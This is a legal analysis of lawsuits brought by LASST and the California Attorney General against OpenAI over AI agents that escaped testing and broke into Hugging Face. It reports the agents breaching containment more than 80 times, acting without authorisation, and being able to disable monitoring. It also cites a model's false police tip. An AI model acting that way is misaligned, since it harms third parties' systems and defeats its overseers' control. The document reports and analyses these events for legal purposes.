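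Accounts of the timing differ. The first private lawsuit places the main events on 10 and 11 July, while the California Attorney General says the attack lasted about two and a half days. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General's announcement on behalf of 15 states, also calls it a "days-long hack". According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took under 13 hours to turn limited access into extensive control. That figure covers only this stage of the attack, so it does not necessarily contradict the longer estimate. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, dates the attack to 21 July. That was the day OpenAI announced it, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

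The duration affects the legal claims, because a longer attack gave OpenAI more time to notice and stop it.

OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that Anthropic's Claude reached Georgia's vote-count data without paying for access.

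### *LASST v. OpenAI*

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code.

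Section 502 lets the owner of a computer or its data sue for damages, but LASST owned neither. It therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are unfair or break another law. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident.

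The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. But an organisation cannot count time spent preparing its lawsuit. LASST will need to show that the briefings were part of its ordinary mission, and that it would have given them even if it had not planned to sue.

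LASST attributes the break-in to OpenAI in two ways. It alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The allegation about the agents depends heavily on section 1714.46. LASST argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI and "is thus responsible". But the section only restricts what OpenAI can argue, and does not treat a company as knowing whatever its software has worked out. A court would have to accept that an AI agent's written reasoning amounts to knowledge, and then find another rule that attributes that knowledge to OpenAI. This would be a large step, because courts have been reluctant to combine the knowledge of a principal and an agent even when the agent is human.

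The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI could argue that LASST's staff chose how to spend their time. LASST would answer that its staff had nothing to give briefings about before the attack.

The allegation about employees is more conventional and depends on what they knew. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without some safeguards it uses in its released products. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the broader allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control.

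In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If a California judge used this test, the two-day restart would be good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of wilful blindness, because a company that takes a compromised system offline seems to be responding to the problem. LASST would have a much better case if it obtained internal messages in which staff predicted another escape and decided not to look for one.

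OpenAI's best evidence that nobody knew is that the agents acted without telling anyone. LASST might object that this amounts to the forbidden defence, since section 1714.46 lists causation and foreseeability as permitted arguments but not lack of knowledge. A court should probably admit the evidence, because otherwise a claimant could win a case that requires knowledge while preventing the defendant from showing that it had none.

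LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that an injunction might push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. But if OpenAI did not know about the July attack while it was happening, an order against knowing access would not have prevented it. The order might still have some effect, because OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance after a second attack.

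OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". No further steps in the case have been reported since the complaint was filed.

Whitmer is also one of the lawyers behind the Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit, which four nonprofits filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The suit makes a similar claim under the Unfair Competition Law about frontier AI development in general. The complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's share filing that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. If so, no judgment after such a disaster would compensate most victims, which is a reason to seek an injunction beforehand.

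### *People v. OpenAI*

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on behalf of the people of California. His suit does not depend on anyone having known about the attack. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had decided to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The relevant conduct is therefore the human decisions about testing that led to the agents' actions.

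Bonta relies partly on public nuisance. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Traditional examples include blocking a road and polluting a river.

A defendant can be liable if it created or helped to create the harmful condition, so the state does not have to identify an employee who carried out the attack. In *R v Stephens* (1866), workers at a Welsh slate quarry tipped rubbish into a river and obstructed boats. The quarry's owner was over 80, did not supervise the work and had apparently forbidden the tipping, but he was liable for the public nuisance. An AI agent is not a worker, but the reasoning about someone who runs a business for profit and leaves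 the work to others would apply fairly well to OpenAI.

The state does not need Hugging Face's cooperation either, because public nuisance is a wrong to the public and an authorised official can sue to end it. A private person can sue only if they have suffered a special injury.

A danger can also be a nuisance before it causes harm. In *R v Lister* (1857), an English court upheld a conviction for storing a large quantity of highly inflammable liquid in a London warehouse, although it had not caught fire. By analogy, the state could challenge unsafe testing as a nuisance even if the next group of agents never escapes.

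The best Californian precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Three companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. The Court of Appeal held them liable for a public nuisance and required them to pay for making older houses safe, without proof of whose paint was on which wall. They settled for $305 million in 2019. Other states have been less willing to extend nuisance this way. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law was a poor way to regulate products.

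OpenAI could argue that the attack harmed one company, not the public. The state would have to persuade the court that the continuing risk to other computers is serious enough to count as an interference with the public's rights. The 80 losses of control would help the state's case, and would help more if many of them affected anyone outside OpenAI. An agent that enters the wrong part of OpenAI's own network threatens the public much less than one that enters a hospital's network.

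OpenAI could also argue there is nothing left to abate because it has strengthened its safeguards. The state says it cannot tell how much risk remains. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". Boone explains that Bonta also points to OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

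The rest of the state's case is less novel. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. People at OpenAI presumably wrote or approved those assurances, so the court would not have to attribute an AI agent's actions to the company. The state also need not prove that a particular customer relied on the assurances, only that they were likely to deceive the public. This may be the easiest part of the case to prove, although the court would still have to find specific statements that were misleading when OpenAI made them.

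The state wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, disgorgement of profits and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties depend on what counts as one violation:

| If each of these is a violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
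| Misleading communication to the public | Unknown | Possibly much more |

California judges have considerable discretion in how they count violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, largely by counting individual communications. Counting each of the agents' 17,600 actions would be harder to justify, because the state argues that OpenAI's decisions were unlawful, and OpenAI made fewer decisions than that.

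None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by agents. The comparison with other labs is relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but American courts since *The T.J. Hooper* have been willing to find a whole industry careless. The comparison could also hurt OpenAI, because a risk that every lab had identified was plainly foreseeable.

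The filing is the latest reported step in this case too. Bonta discussed it in his newsletter of 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No judge has yet ruled on the allegations in either suit.

### Intent under the federal hacking statute

A claim under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be more difficult, because the Act requires intentional access without authorisation. The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself from computer to computer. He meant it to be harmless, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and disabled machines across the country. Dealing with it cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. The appeals court upheld his conviction because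 he had intended the unauthorised access, even though he had not intended the damage.

A claimant could argue that OpenAI was in the same position as Morris, because it deliberately set its agents to hack and, like him, did not need to choose each target. But Morris wanted his program to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to attack targets inside the test, which they had permission to do, and had put up a barrier to keep them there. OpenAI has the better argument on this point, because intending to hack a practice target does not amount to intending to hack Hugging Face.

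The claimant might then argue transferred intent. In *Talmage v. Smith* (1894), a man threw a stick at one boy on his shed, hit another in the eye, and was liable to the boy he hit. But he had meant to do something unlawful to the first boy, whereas OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test systems.

A more promising argument is based on what OpenAI expected when it restarted the tests on 7 July. If its staff were practically certain that agents would get out again and enter other people's computers, a court might treat this as intention. How strongly the more than 80 losses of control support this argument depends on when they happened and how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty escapes in 100 tests would make another almost certain, but if there were a million tests, an escape in any one of them would be unlikely.

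The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which suggests that Congress did not want it to cover careless software development. OpenAI would say that a complaint about inadequate safeguards is such a claim. The claimant could reply that the complaint is about how OpenAI ran the tests, not how it designed the models, but this argument would still not establish intention.

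California's section 502 is slightly easier to satisfy because it requires knowledge rather than intent. If an OpenAI engineer had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue, the engineer would have known about the access without necessarily intending it. If no one was watching, neither statute fits well.

### What Hugging Face would need to prove

Whitmer called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff", but it has not sued, which Whitmer attributed to "structural reasons". One may be commercial, since Hugging Face hosts models for much of the AI industry and has little to gain from a long legal fight with one of the industry's largest companies.

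If it did sue, a negligence claim would avoid the problem of knowledge, because a company that tests hacking agents can easily foresee that they might attack someone else's computers. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* would be less useful because it is tied to land and covers only certain kinds of loss.

Hugging Face's first difficulty would be showing that its loss is recoverable in negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak drove thousands of people out of their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence. Hugging Face is in a better position than those businesses because the agents entered its own systems. But if the servers worked normally afterwards, OpenAI could argue that the cost of investigating the attack was purely financial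 too.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) would help OpenAI make this argument. A former Intel employee had sent critical emails to up to 35,000 of its staff, and Intel sued for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. Intel lost because the emails had not damaged its computers or stopped them from working, and the time staff spent dealing with the emails did not count as harm to the computers. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim for anything the agents deleted, altered or made unusable, including the cost of restoring it.

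On breach, it could point to the quick restart and the missing safeguards. OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for leaving some safeguards off, since it cannot measure how well a model hacks while preventing it from hacking. But leaving them off makes containment and supervision more important. The state's complaint, as summarised by Headwaters Wire, alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. Breaking an internal policy is good evidence that the precaution was practical, but it is not automatically negligent, since such a rule would discourage companies from having policies.

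Hugging Face would then have to show that monitoring would probably have made a difference. If the attack lasted 60 hours, the agents took about 293 actions an hour on average. At that rate, an alarm that stopped them after one hour would have prevented over 98% of the actions, but not necessarily 98% of the harm, because the most damaging actions might have come early.

OpenAI could respond that its agents might have disabled the alarm, and its own October report would support this. But the argument would be risky, because Hugging Face would reply that OpenAI was careless to run the tests at all if it could neither contain the agents nor monitor them reliably.

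Section 1714.46 would let OpenAI argue that it owes less in damages because Hugging Face's own security was partly to blame. OpenAI could not reduce its share of the fault by blaming the agents, because the section preserves evidence only about the fault of another "person or entity", and the agents are neither.
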